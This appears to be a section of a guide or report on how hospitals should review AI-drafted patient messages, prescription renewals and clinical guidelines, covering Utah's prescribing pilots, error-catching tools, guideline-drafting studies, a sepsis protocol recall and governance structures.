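A risk tier is a class of drafts that receives the same level of review because a mistake would do similar harm. The formula gives a rough way to set the tiers. Ignoring harmful edits, the most time that review of a draft can be worth is

p × c × H / w

The sample table assumes that 2% of drafts in every tier contain an error, that review catches half of these errors, and that a minute of review costs $3. Review then prevents one error per hundred drafts, so reviewing a draft is worth at most 1% of H. All the costs are illustrative.

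| Draft | Average cost of an uncaught error | Most time review is worth | Possible level of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment notice | $20 | 4 seconds | None before sending, with a sample checked later |
| General health information | $100 | 20 seconds | Quick read by trained staff |
| Comment on a routine test result | $300 | 1 minute | Clinician reads it beside the result |
| Reply about symptoms | $1,500 | 5 minutes | Clinician reads the message and chart before the draft |
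| Medication change | $6,000 | 20 minutes | Physician decides first, and a pharmacist checks |

The times are upper limits. A physician who can catch half the errors in a reply about symptoms in two minutes doesn't need to spend five. But a hospital that allows 30 seconds for every draft spends too much time on drafts in the first two rows and far too little on those in the last two.

*Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), a guide for academic medical centres, includes a sample table that sorts AI tools by the type of action they take. Software that only reads the record needs no human approval, and approval is optional for software that routes messages to a clinical queue. A clinician must approve every draft to a patient, every change to the problem or medication list and every order. These rules are easy to enforce because a record system can detect whether software is sending a message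 or changing a prescription. But they require the same review for an appointment notice as for a reply about a child with ketoacidosis, because both are patient communications.

Sorting by content solves that problem but can put messages in the wrong tier. A patient who writes "can I move Thursday's appointment, the chest pain is worse" is reporting an emergency as well as asking to reschedule. If one in 200 bottom-tier messages belongs in the top tier, the average cost of an error in the bottom tier rises from $20 to about $50. A cautious design would move a message up a tier whenever it mentions a symptom or drug, and would accept many false alarms.

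The AMA policies that Tyroch reprints also consider potential harm, but they focus on timing. The greater the potential harm, the earlier in the care plan a physician should exercise clinical judgement. Earlier judgement fits the evidence on anchoring better than a longer final check does, so the last row of the sample table has the physician decide before a draft appears. However, the AMA also requires a physician to give final review to anything AI generates on the physician's behalf, which would rule out the first row for notices sent in a physician's name.

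### Relaxing review in Utah

A new tool has no record, so a hospital has to guess at p. Graduated review begins with a check on every case and relaxes as results come in. Utah's prescription pilots are the clearest public example. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out three phases for Doctronic's renewals. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes similar phases for Legion Health, which renews psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants:

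| Phase | Doctronic, as first signed | Legion Health |
|---|---|---|
| Physician reviews before the pharmacy gets the prescription | First 250 patients | First 250 requests, with over 98% agreement |
| Physician reviews afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests, with over 99% agreement |
| Physician reviews a sample | 5–10% of renewals each month | Random sample each month |

Doctronic's software runs several checks before it recommends anything. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The software compares the prescription with records from Surescripts, a US prescription network, and passes the case to a physician if it finds a newer dose or schedule. It then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illness and overdue blood tests. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from AI and send it back to a company physician.

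The basic flaw in the original terms was that they counted 250 patients across Doctronic's whole list of about 190 drugs. The list ranged from melatonin and vitamin D to apixaban, a blood thinner, and flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms but can also cause dangerous ones. Patients taking allergy tablets and blood pressure pills could have made up the whole count, and the software could then have renewed a riskier drug that no physician had ever seen it handle.

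The state has since fixed much of this. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, each group of medications now has to reach 250 prescriptions before it can advance, and the office must still approve the move. The state has also removed flecainide from the list, along with butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills. These changes amount to risk tiers within the pilot, which is a real improvement.

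Even so, if physicians find no harmful errors in 250 renewals, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2%, assuming they notice every error. If they notice only a third, it could be as high as about 3.6%. A poor catch rate therefore lets errors through and also makes the software look ready for lighter review.

Legion's thresholds allow at most four disagreements in the first 250 requests and nine in the next 1,000. Doctronic's signed agreement lists the rates Doctronic must track, including how often it agrees with physicians, but sets no required level for any of them. Neither the pilot's early agreement rate of 91% nor the 97% reached after a second opinion would meet Legion's first threshold, although Legion's narrower list of drugs may make agreement easier.

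The American College of Physicians, which represents internists, objected in a letter to the chair of Utah's medical board that agreement rates alone don't establish that the tool is safe for independent use. It added that a refill request can be a chance to notice a worsening condition or a complication from the drug. A physician and the software can agree on a renewal and both miss that the patient should be seen. Utah has considered more than agreement rates. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reports that Doctronic rated the risk in each reported disagreement no higher than "minor-to-moderate". An outside team that tried to break the system found potential weaknesses, but the office thinks the safeguards make harm to ordinary users unlikely.

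In the second phase, physicians review prescriptions after the pharmacy has them, so a physician who finds an error may be correcting something the patient has been taking for days. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* accepts review after the fact only when people can readily reverse the action, there are too many cases to approve one by one, and a reliable mechanism picks out unusual cases before they do harm. A month of an unnecessary allergy tablet meets the first condition, but a week on the wrong dose of a blood thinner may not. It's also unclear how many decisions physicians will review. The agreement calls for review of every decision, but Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will sample 10% of cases.

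By the third phase, review serves more to warn of a widespread problem than to catch individual errors. Suppose the software handles 1,000 renewals a month, 1% are harmful, and physicians check 100 and notice a third of the harmful ones. They would have about a 28% chance of noticing at least one harmful renewal that month. If an update raised the harmful share to 10%, the chance would be about 97%. Sampling can therefore detect a sudden, large decline in quality fairly quickly, but a gradual one could go unnoticed for a long time.

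A record is also good evidence only for the version of the software that produced it. Doctronic has talked about tuning its system to approve more renewals, and after a change like that, the affected drugs should go back to the first phase.

Under the signed agreement, Utah's licensing division won't discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber on renewals that the software authorised, as long as the physician had no direct contact with the patient. Patients can still sue, and the company must carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure itself. The arrangement seems sensible for a physician who will never see most of the prescriptions, but it means that prescriptions are issued under a physician's name with very little review.

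The programme is growing anyway. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports three more pilots that could end with AI providing care plans and medications without human review. They begin cautiously. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review for Nolla Health's acne software. The state says that missing a benchmark stops a company's progress rather than just delaying it, and that it wants stronger evidence as the possible harm rises. Both rules are good if the benchmarks measure the right thing.

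### Tools meant to raise the catch rate

A hospital that can't get p low enough can try to raise c. Most of the tools for doing so are plausible but have little direct evidence behind them. The best result so far is the 7.6-point gain from showing reliability warnings beside AI recommendations, but that trial tested diagnosis, not the review of drafts.

**Links to sources.** Some scribes let a clinician select a phrase in the note and see or hear the part of the conversation it came from. This should make invented facts much easier to catch, since nothing in the conversation would support a false allergy, for example. The overseers in the g-AMIE trial had the transcript beside the note and seem to have corrected invented facts consistently. Links do little to reveal omissions, because a missing symptom has no phrase to select. They can also make people too trusting, as with the dermatologists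 who trusted well-cited wrong answers. They may not save time either. Physicians in the chronic disease pilot had the data next to every passage and still felt they saved no time. No trial appears to have compared the share of errors reviewers catch with and without links.

A second model can read every draft before the physician does and flag possible errors. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* (Gleason, Kidu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test environment built at Johns Hopkins in which a model identifies who wrote a portal message, categorises it, flags urgency and drafts a reply. This takes about five seconds and costs at most about 4.4 cents. If 1.6% of drafts are harmful and H is $500, a checker at that price would cover its cost by catching one in every 180 harmful errors.

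False alarms cost far more than the computing needed to run the checker. If the checker flags a fifth of drafts and each flag takes a physician a minute, that adds 60 cents a draft. To justify its cost, the checker then has to catch about 8% of the harmful errors that the physician would have missed. Physicians who see too many false flags will also start dismissing the true ones.

Gleason and colleagues didn't report how accurately their system flags urgent messages. The Stanford work on guardrails for portal drafts tested a checker that agreed with human reviewers on 33% of messages. Agreement rose to 50% when the checker had access to similar past exchanges, a useful gain from a low base. In the first example, where physicians caught 30% of errors and needed to catch 77%, a checker would have to find about two-thirds of the errors they missed. A checker built on the same model as the drafting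 tool may well fail to detect the errors that tool makes.

A hospital can test its physicians' review by adding drafts with known errors to the queue, counting how many of the errors physicians correct, and intercepting the test replies before they reach a patient. Airport security similarly projects images of weapons onto scans of real luggage.

There are two reasons to plant errors. The first is that it's about the only practical way to measure c on the job. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* suggests tracking how often clinicians override the AI and treating a rate near zero as a warning sign. That's easy and worth doing, but a healthy rate of edits is little evidence that clinicians are catching the errors, as the Biro simulation showed.

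The other reason to plant errors is to keep reviewers vigilant. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in images resembling luggage scans. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Planted errors would make errors in drafts less rare. No one seems to have published a trial of this in draft review, so it is unknown whether it would help physicians who read text or whether the effect would last.

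If 20 physicians each review 40 drafts a day and one draft in 50 is a test, the department gets 100 results in just over a week, enough to estimate its catch rate to within about ten percentage points. The same estimate for one physician would take about six months. It would therefore be fairer to use the results to judge departments and software, not individuals, and staff would accept this more readily.

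**Limits on volume.** A hospital could cap the number of drafts a physician reviews in a session. American rules already limit technicians who screen cervical smears to 100 slides a day, and the laboratory must recheck at least 10% of the cases a technician reads as normal. Those rules followed reports of missed cancers at overloaded laboratories. Screening smears is much like checking drafts, since most slides are fine and the rare exception matters a great deal. Nobody has tested a cap for AI drafts, so any number would be arbitrary. A hospital that plants errors in drafts to test its reviewers could find its own cap by checking whether physicians catch fewer of them towards the end of a long queue.

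### The clinician writes and the AI checks

All of these tools try to help a person catch a machine's mistakes, but Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, tested one that checks the clinician's work. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes the tool, AI Consult, which is built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The clinician sees the patient and fills in the record as usual. At key points the software reviews the entries and returns a green, yellow or red signal. Green means no concerns, yellow offers optional advice, and red requires the clinician to look at the concern before going on. The clinician still decides what to do.

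Penda had tried simpler versions first. One used fixed decision trees to give reminders for common conditions, but it couldn't handle the variety of cases Penda's clinicians saw. An early version based on a language model brought some improvement, but Penda concluded that the tool needed to interrupt clinicians only when it mattered, to avoid tiring them with alerts.

The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics and compared clinicians who had AI Consult with clinicians who didn't. In a sample of records rated by independent physicians, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. These are relative reductions, so most of the errors remained. Patients in the two groups were about equally likely to say they felt better afterwards, and the study couldn't show a difference in their health.

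OpenAI helped run the study and supplied the model, which is a reason for some caution. Penda also worked hard to get clinicians to use the tool, through coaching and feedback, and a clinic that only switched it on might benefit much less. Still, the study provides evidence from real patients that the arrangement reduces errors, and there is no such evidence yet for reviewed drafts.

It works partly because the AI's signal appears after the clinician has formed an opinion, so there's no draft to anchor on. If the software misses something, the patient gets the care they would have had anyway. A false alarm can still lead a clinician to abandon a correct decision, but the clinician has to actively change their mind, whereas they can approve a faulty draft with a click.

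Order may matter less than this suggests. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett and colleagues randomised 70 clinicians to diagnose written cases with conventional resources or with an AI opinion shown either before or after they gave their own. Accuracy was 75% with conventional resources, 85% when the AI opinion came first and 82% when it came second, and the difference between the last two wasn't significant. However, the AI was right about 90% of the time on its own, so anchoring on it mostly helped. A trial with more wrong AI opinions would better test whether showing the AI's opinion second protects against its errors.

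The drawback of having AI check a clinician's writing is that the clinician still does all the writing. In the earlier illustration, an unaided reply carries a 1% risk of a $500 error. If an AI check removed 16% of those errors, as at Penda, it would be worth 80 cents a reply, or 16 seconds of the physician's attention. For a medication change, where an error costs $6,000, it would be worth just over three minutes. A hospital could reasonably use AI drafts for the lower tiers, where typing is most of the work, and have clinicians write first for the upper tiers.

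## AI-drafted guidelines and hospital protocols

None of the sample tiers suits a hospital protocol, because a protocol affects many patients. A guideline is a set of recommendations for treating a condition, usually from a specialist society or national body. Hospitals turn guidelines into care pathways, which lay out the steps for a typical patient, and standard order sets, which let a clinician order a preselected group of tests and drugs in a few clicks. Because a committee has already approved the order set, clinicians have less reason to question a dose in it than a dose a colleague chose for a single patient.

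A committee of several experts can spend weeks on a protocol, while the reply about a sick child has to go out within hours. By the earlier formula, much of the committee's time is worth paying for. Suppose a protocol covers 2,000 patients a year and a mistake in it would cause an average of $50 of harm to each, or $100,000 in total. If the draft has a 10% chance of containing such a mistake and review would catch it half the time, the hospital can justify up to about 28 hours of physician time.

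As with Utah's paired physicians, extra reviewers help most when their misses are unrelated. If four reviewers each independently caught a third of errors, together they would catch about 80%. Committee members who all read the same draft and assume someone else checked the doses will catch fewer.

### How GRADE works

Many guideline panels use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which separates the certainty of the evidence from the strength of the recommendation. Certainty can be high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high, and observational studies traditionally start at low. Reviewers then lower the rating if the studies were prone to bias, disagreed with each other, involved different patients or treatments from those in question, or gave imprecise results, or if unfavourable findings probably went unpublished. They can raise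 the rating if the effect is very large.

The panel then also weighs harms, cost, fairness, practicality and what patients value, and recommends for or against the treatment, strongly or weakly. In 2016 the Surviving Sepsis Campaign, an international guideline group, strongly recommended a minimum volume of intravenous fluid in the first three hours for patients whose sepsis had reduced blood flow to their organs. In 2021 it kept the volume but downgraded the recommendation to weak. Both panels rated the evidence as low quality, so they differed in how firmly they were willing to advise on weak evidence.

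### From the question to the data

*GUIDE* (Lin, Di and colleagues, 2026) tested AI at each step of this process. The system, built at an eye hospital in Guangzhou, uses several AI agents, each with its own task. Experts always check the most important outputs, and check others only when an automated reviewer detects a problem, such as two agents disagreeing. The team ran GUIDE on 12 questions from eye guidelines by England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) and compared its results with NICE's. They tested each step separately, starting each one from NICE's own material, so errors couldn't carry over from one step to the next.

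Work on a guideline begins with a question in a standard form, which specifies the patients, treatment, comparison and outcomes. GUIDE drafted the question in under half a minute, but the panel still has to decide which outcomes matter. When the same team later updated a cataract guideline, GUIDE's draft left out costs and resource use, and the experts had to add them.

The literature search took about nine minutes per question and found 98.8% of the studies NICE had included, but fewer than one in 200 of the records it returned were relevant. Experts need to set sensible limits on the search. The first cataract search returned 9,740 records, and the experts reduced this to 1,111 by restricting it to randomised trials and systematic reviews.

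Study selection screens titles and abstracts first, then full papers. GUIDE took 76 minutes per question, including 16 minutes of an expert's time, and ended up with 88.9% of NICE's studies. A missing trial matters most when there are only three or four on a question, and the panel can't tell from the evidence table that it is missing.

A pilot by the American Gastroenterological Association did better on a narrower task. According to MDedge's *Large Language Models Cut Time, Cost of Guideline Development*, two models screened 4,377 abstracts for a Crohn's disease guideline in 48 minutes, compared with almost 13 hours for human screeners. They kept all 25 relevant randomised trials, along with 393 other papers that people still had to sort. Across the five topics with published counts, the models missed none of 83 trials, which is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 3.6%. The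 pilot didn't test the models on observational studies, which are often the main evidence on rare harms.

Screening cost about $100 per review instead of $2,500. A typical guideline from the association needs 5 to 15 reviews and costs more than $140,000, so the saving would be $12,000 to $36,000. That's useful, but most of the cost remains, as does most of the 60 or more weeks a guideline takes. The panel still has to decide whether borderline studies are similar enough to count.

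Data extraction means copying results from each paper into a table. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared two methods in six ongoing reviews: extraction by versions of the Claude model with a person verifying the data, and extraction done entirely by people. Accuracy was 91.0% with AI and 89.0% without, and AI saved a median of 41 minutes per study. Major errors affected 2.5% of items with AI and 2.7% without, which is roughly four per study by either method, given about 148 items per study. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may well do better.

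GUIDE extracted 98.0% of items correctly from the eye studies, and every error was a missing number. Two agents read each paper separately, and the system alerted an expert when their answers differed. If both agents left out the same number, the expert received no alert. On 20 further questions from other specialties, accuracy fell to 81.1%, again because of omissions.

AI can omit a result when extracting data from a paper, just as it can omit a symptom from a scribe note, but a guideline panel can catch the omission more easily. The panel can list the results it expects from each paper before extraction starts, so that a missing result leaves an empty cell. Someone then has to check whether the paper reports that result.

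### Ratings, recommendations and wording

AI is less reliable at judging how far to trust a study. *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* reports that models' overall ratings of bias matched those in Cochrane systematic reviews in 57.5% to 70% of cases. Human reviewers don't always agree with each other either. According to *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias*, the higher published figures for their agreement are about 80%.

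One mistake in the GUIDE tests shows why this step is difficult. Researchers often hide the order of treatments in sealed envelopes so that nobody can steer particular patients into one group. An agent working alone rated the risk of bias as low based on the word "sealed". The experts noticed that the paper didn't explain how the process worked and treated that as a warning.

Lin and colleagues also ran the 12 eye questions with a single model and no expert:

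| Result compared with NICE | Experts and automated checks | One model, no checks |
|---|---|---|
| NICE's studies still included after screening | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| Included studies that NICE had also included | 84.6% | 66.1% |
| Data extracted correctly | 98.0% | 85.3% |
| Same rating for risk of bias | 82.8% | 69.5% |
| Same rating for certainty of evidence | 86.1% | 68.8% |
| Recommendation exactly consistent with NICE's | 83.3% | 50.0% |

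The checks clearly helped, but the table doesn't show how much of the improvement came from people. The second version also dropped the extra agents and the automated reviewer, so part of the improvement may have come from a second model's review.

Models' draft recommendations often agree with those of expert panels. Zhao, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *From Evidence to Recommendations With Large Language Models*, gave five early models, including ChatGPT-3.5, the evidence behind published recommendations and found average consistency between 50% and 91.7%. A model may agree with a published guideline because the guideline was in its training data, so Lin's team also tested GUIDE on six questions that NICE had answered after the model's training ended. All six recommendations pointed in the same direction as NICE's. With only six questions, the true rate of agreement could be as low as about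 60%.

Śmietański, Zamkowski and Tyszka (2026) compared a model with a panel more closely in *Lessons Learned From AI-Assisted Guideline Generation in Parastomal Hernia Repair*. They gave 52 clinical papers to GPT-5.1 and asked it nine questions that a European Hernia Society panel had considered in 2017, about hernias beside a stoma (an opening in the abdomen for waste). The paper counts six of the nine answers as full or near-full matches, though its detailed comparison rates four as only partial.

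The agreement is weak evidence of independent skill because the researchers also gave the model the 2017 guideline, with an instruction not to simply copy it. The disagreements are more informative. The panel found the evidence too poor to recommend for or against leaving a hernia alone if it causes few symptoms, whereas GPT-5.1 weakly recommended watching and waiting. The model also weakly favoured keyhole surgery in suitable patients, while the panel stayed neutral. It recommended strongly against a type of collagen mesh, based on a single series of patients with poor results.

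A panel that declines to make a recommendation has made a decision, and an AI draft can reverse it without anyone noticing. Panel members should therefore vote on whether the evidence supports any recommendation before they read the model's answer. Some clinicians would still welcome a cautious suggestion where a panel offers none. The study used one model in one conversation, so another run might have produced different advice.

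The panel should check the wording separately. NICE uses "offer" for a strong recommendation and "consider" for a weaker one, so swapping them changes the advice. *Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses* warns that models may turn cautious recommendations into definite instructions. Order sets carry the same risk, because a box ticked by default can make a weak suggestion look like standard treatment. The panel should approve the summary and the order set as well as the full text.

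### An update in 192 minutes

Slow updates harm patients too. In 2017 NICE advised against offering multifocal lenses, which focus at more than one distance, to people having cataract surgery. Lin's team had one group update that advice with GUIDE and another update it without AI. Both groups found enough new evidence to change the advice to "consider".

Fifteen eye specialists then rated the three versions without knowing where each came from. Two agreed with the 2017 version, 10 with the AI-assisted update and 11 with the human one. Fifteen raters are too few to prove that the updates were equally good, but far more of them agreed with each update than with the 2017 version.

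The AI-assisted update took 192 minutes, including 65 minutes of experts' time, and the human update took 23 days. Those figures overstate the time AI saved because the two groups made the final decision differently. In the human group, an eight-member committee deliberated over three days. In the AI group, two specialists joined a simulated panel in which software played the other roles, including the patient. The experts spent about 51 of their 65 minutes on screening, data extraction and evidence rating, so they spent at most 14 minutes on the question, the search and the recommendation.

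A fairer comparison leaves out the committee. The human group recorded 138 hours on screening, extraction and rating, while the AI group used less than an hour of expert time. A guideline body could use AI for these steps, keep its full committee, including real patients, and still finish weeks earlier.

It's less clear that the committee would catch the AI's mistakes. No published study appears to have planted errors in an AI-drafted guideline and counted how many a panel found. In the Biro simulation, physicians working alone and quickly caught about a third of the errors, and a panel might catch more. But a panel that receives a neat evidence table rarely has reason to go back to the original papers.

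### Invented and misread references

A false reference can make an unsupported recommendation look well founded. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* examined references that chatbots supplied on the intensive care of brain injury and disease. GPT fabricated 27% of its references, and Grok fabricated 50%. Some of the fabrications were guideline updates with plausible authors and page numbers.

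The rate of invented references depends heavily on the task. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* covered four heart topics and found that no tool invented a reference in lists of up to ten. When asked for longer lists, ChatGPT-5 invented ten references, or 17%, all after the eleventh in a list. A panel that asks for "all the evidence" on a new treatment is therefore more likely to get false references than one that asks for a few key trials.

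Software can check whether a cited paper exists by searching several databases. It is harder to detect a real paper that doesn't support the claim, because someone has to read the relevant passage. Jung, Yoo and colleagues (2026) warn that either kind of false citation can distort estimates of risk and the resulting recommendations (*Citation integrity in the AI era*).

A reference can also be real but out of date. *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations* describes a test of GPT-4 a few days after the World Health Organization (WHO) published new advice on hepatitis B. The model's answers matched the new guideline 51% of the time without the guideline text and 91% with it. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, retrieving the relevant guideline text cut the rate of invented content from 42%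 to 4%. Hospitals should supply the current guideline whenever they ask for a draft, but someone still has to check the result because it may contain invented content.

Zhang and Fu (2026), in *Ensuring trustworthy AI assisted guideline development for clinical practice*, propose a format that would make this check faster. Each draft recommendation would come with links to the supporting passages, a table of results and a list of the databases the software searched. They were responding to Quicker, a system that drafted a recommendation in 20 to 40 minutes but extracted numbers with only about 72% precision. They suggest checking the most important trials and a sample of borderline ones, because rechecking everything would use up the time saved. They haven't tested the proposal. Checking every number seems practical for a hospital protocol, which may contain only a few dozen doses and time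 limits.

### What the guideline bodies require

The main organisations broadly agree that people should disclose their use of AI and remain responsible for the result. Their guidance differs in its intended audience and how demanding it is.

The Guidelines International Network (GIN) connects organisations that write guidelines. In *Guidelines International Network*, Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues (2025) set out its eight principles for using AI: transparency, preplanning, additionality, credibility, ethics, accountability, compliance and evaluation. Preplanning means deciding how to use AI before the work begins, and additionality means that AI should add something worthwhile. The principles give no detailed instructions for particular tools. GIN is developing a checklist to help panels plan and report their use of AI, according to the *Protocol for the Creation of the Guidelines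 International Network–McMaster Guideline Development Checklist* extension.

RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis) covers the evidence reviews on which guidelines depend. Cochrane and three similar organisations adopted a joint position based on it, *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025). Under this position, review authors must report AI use fully and must not let it compromise the rigour of the review. They remain accountable for the content, methods and findings, and for the decision to use AI.

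NICE's *Our position on the use of AI in evidence generation and reporting* is for manufacturers and others who submit evidence to NICE. Under this position, they should justify using AI, state their assumptions and discuss their plans with NICE. If a more familiar and explainable method might work well enough, they should present its results first. NICE plans to replace this position with broader guidance. It is also exploring AI for its own guideline development. *Guidance and plans for AI at NICE* (Sonabend-Friend, 2026) lists in-house experiments and living systematic reviews, which reviewers update as new studies appear.

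WHO has said less about guideline panels. WHO's *Artificial intelligence and evidence-informed policy* (2026) is a discussion paper, so it doesn't set rules. In a separate list of permitted and forbidden practices, WHO (2026) allows a contractor to use AI on a public health campaign only if the finished product discloses that AI was used and why. In its general 2021 ethics guidance on AI in health, WHO says people should stay in control of medical decisions.

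| Organisation | Main audience | Disclosure | Final responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | Guideline developers | Structured reporting of AI use | Accountability is a principle |
| Cochrane and partners | Authors of evidence reviews | Full and transparent reporting | The authors, explicitly |
| NICE | Organisations submitting evidence | Reasons for using AI, and assumptions | Submitters justify their methods |
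| WHO | Its contractors, in the campaign example | Statement in the finished product | People, under its general ethics guidance |

Cochrane and its partners assign responsibility most clearly, but their rule covers only the evidence review. A panel that relies on the review makes a separate decision and should be accountable for it. If the review misses a trial, its authors can say they supplied only a summary, and the panel can say it trusted them. The two groups should agree in advance who checks the handover.

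Disclosure is useful only if it's specific. A reader learns little from "AI assisted with this guideline." A better statement would name the model and version and list the steps it performed, who checked each one, and how many errors they corrected. None of these documents is written mainly for hospital committees, but a hospital could adopt GIN's principles without much trouble.

### A sepsis protocol from draft to recall

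Suppose a hospital wants to update its protocol for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An emergency physician agrees to be the named author and lists what the update should cover. A pharmacist takes responsibility for the doses and a senior nurse for the monitoring steps. The protocol carries their names, along with the name and version of the model that drafted it. Their approval covers patients none of them will meet, unlike the sign-off on a single reply.

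The protocol's author gives the model the old version, the hospital's data on antibiotic resistance and the guideline to follow. The model returns a draft within minutes. The draft requires antibiotics within an hour for everyone with suspected sepsis, and cites the Surviving Sepsis Campaign's 2021 guideline.

A librarian or a second clinician then checks that each cited document exists and that no newer edition has replaced it, and reads the cited passage. The 2021 guideline sets the one-hour target for antibiotics for patients who may be in shock or very probably have sepsis. If sepsis is only possible and there is no shock, it allows up to three hours so that staff can look for other causes. The author restores this distinction because the draft omitted it, which would have led to many patients getting antibiotics they didn't need.

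An infectious disease specialist and an intensive care nurse who had no part in the draft then carry out an independent second review. Before opening the draft, each works from the guideline to list the steps they would expect to see, then compares the draft with that list. This protects them from anchoring and gives them a chance of noticing what's missing. They send their comments separately, before the committee meets, so that the more senior reviewer doesn't decide for everyone.

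Version control can also help reviewers catch omissions. The hospital numbers each version, keeps the old ones and records who changed what. Software can then show the old and new text side by side, so a missing line appears as a deletion. This works badly if the model has reworded the whole document, because one dangerous deletion may be hard to spot among 200 harmless changes. The author should tell the model to change a sentence only when there is a reason to.

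Suppose the author forgets, and the draft loses a line telling staff to check kidney function and the blood level of gentamicin before giving a second dose. This antibiotic can damage the kidneys and hearing if it builds up in the body. Both reviewers miss the omission, the committee approves version 5, and the order set goes live.

Version 5 expires in two years, and the author must review it sooner if the national guideline changes. The order set should remain available after the expiry date so that staff still have a protocol for an emergency. The system should warn the author three months before that date, then the chief medical officer, and mark the protocol as overdue if nobody acts.

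After 12 days, a ward pharmacist notices that a patient with failing kidneys is due another dose. The hospital stops the affected order at once. Version 4 has the outdated advice that prompted the update, so instead of bringing it back, the pharmacist and author restore the missing line and issue version 5.1 the same afternoon. A second pharmacist checks the correction before it goes live.

The hospital also has to find the patients it treated under version 5. If it treated five a day, there are 60 to consider. Because each order carries the protocol's version number, the record system can pick out the 15 who received more than one dose of gentamicin. A clinician checks their kidney function, asks about their hearing and tells them what happened. Without version numbers, staff would have to search the charts by hand.

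Copies of the old text take longer to track down. Version 5 may be on pocket cards, in training slides and at a smaller hospital nearby that borrowed it. An AI tool that retrieves hospital protocols when it drafts advice may keep using the faulty version until someone removes it from the tool's files. The author should keep a list of everywhere the protocol goes and ask each recipient to confirm that they have stopped using version 5.

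## What the organisation must put in place

The recall in the last example worked because every order carried the protocol's version number. AI-drafted replies need similar records, and a hospital needs people with the authority to act on them. Suppose a hospital wants software to draft portal replies for its 20 primary care physicians. The table shows one reasonable way to divide the decisions, from requesting the tool to renewing it.

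| Step | Who decides | Evidence | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Head of primary care, who becomes the clinical owner | Message numbers and current reply times | Entry in the hospital's list of AI tools |
| Risk assessment | AI governance committee | Likely errors and the harm each could do | Risk tier and review rule for each kind of message |
| Contract | Chief medical information officer, with legal advice | Vendor's test results and its terms on updates | Signed contract |
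| Local test | AI governance committee | Drafts for past messages, checked against the chart | Test messages, errors found and pass mark |
| Limited launch | AI governance committee | Two months' results from five volunteer physicians | Launch report and changes made |
| Monitoring | Clinical owner | Rechecked drafts, staff feedback and incident reports | Monthly report to the committee |
| Incident | Patient safety lead | Audit log, chart and staff interviews | Incident report with cause and remedy |
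| Suspension | Senior physician on call | A breach of a limit set in advance | Time, reason and who gave the order |
| Renewal | AI governance committee | A year's results | Dated decision with reasons |

Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026), in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, recommend separating the people who run a tool from those who oversee it. A hospital needs one owner who knows how the clinicians work and another who knows the product, even for software it buys. If possible, neither should sit on the team that judges the results. When an owner changes jobs, the hospital has to name a successor, or the monthly reports will stop.

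Joyce and colleagues describe how Bryan Health assesses risk. A central group first decides whether a proposal needs the full 60-question assessment. Five groups each have their own 12 questions, covering clinical care, IT and security, legal matters, quality, and data analysis.

The contract should specify who pays for a lawsuit and give the hospital advance notice of any change to the model, access to the original drafts, and the right to switch the tool off without a penalty. The AMA's *AI Tool Evaluation Guide* (2025) suggests asking who will monitor performance and how the hospital will review and approve updates.

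The local test should include the kinds of patients the tool will write for. AMA's *Right processes, people are critical to health AI implementation* describes a physician who noticed that an AI assessment of a child was wrong. Nobody had tested the tool on children, and the software should have shown its assessments only for adults. Urgent messages are rare, so the hospital should add extra ones to its test. Even if the tool handles 50 out of 50 correctly, it could still fail on up to about 6% of urgent messages.

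A short demonstration can't replace this test. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes a hospital that showed its new tool to physician representatives in a one-hour session before launch. The medical leadership then authorised the tool, and its use was optional. An hour is long enough to find a confusing screen, but probably too short to find an error that occurs in one draft in a hundred.

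### Guidance from the Joint Commission and the AMA

The main American guidance comes from the Joint Commission, which accredits most of the country's hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems and technology companies. Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, published in September 2025, has seven elements:

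- policies and a governance structure
- patient privacy and transparency
- data security
- ongoing quality monitoring
- voluntary reporting of safety events, without naming the hospital
- assessment of risk and bias
- education and training

Hospitals don't have to follow the Joint Commission's guidance on AI. Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen note in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* that the Commission hasn't made it a condition of accreditation, which hospitals need in order to bill insurers. The Commission launched a voluntary certification in June 2026. Hooper Lundy's *Joint Commission Launches AI Governance Certification for Health Care* (2026) explains that it assesses the organisation, not individual products, so a certified hospital could still have a poor drafting tool.

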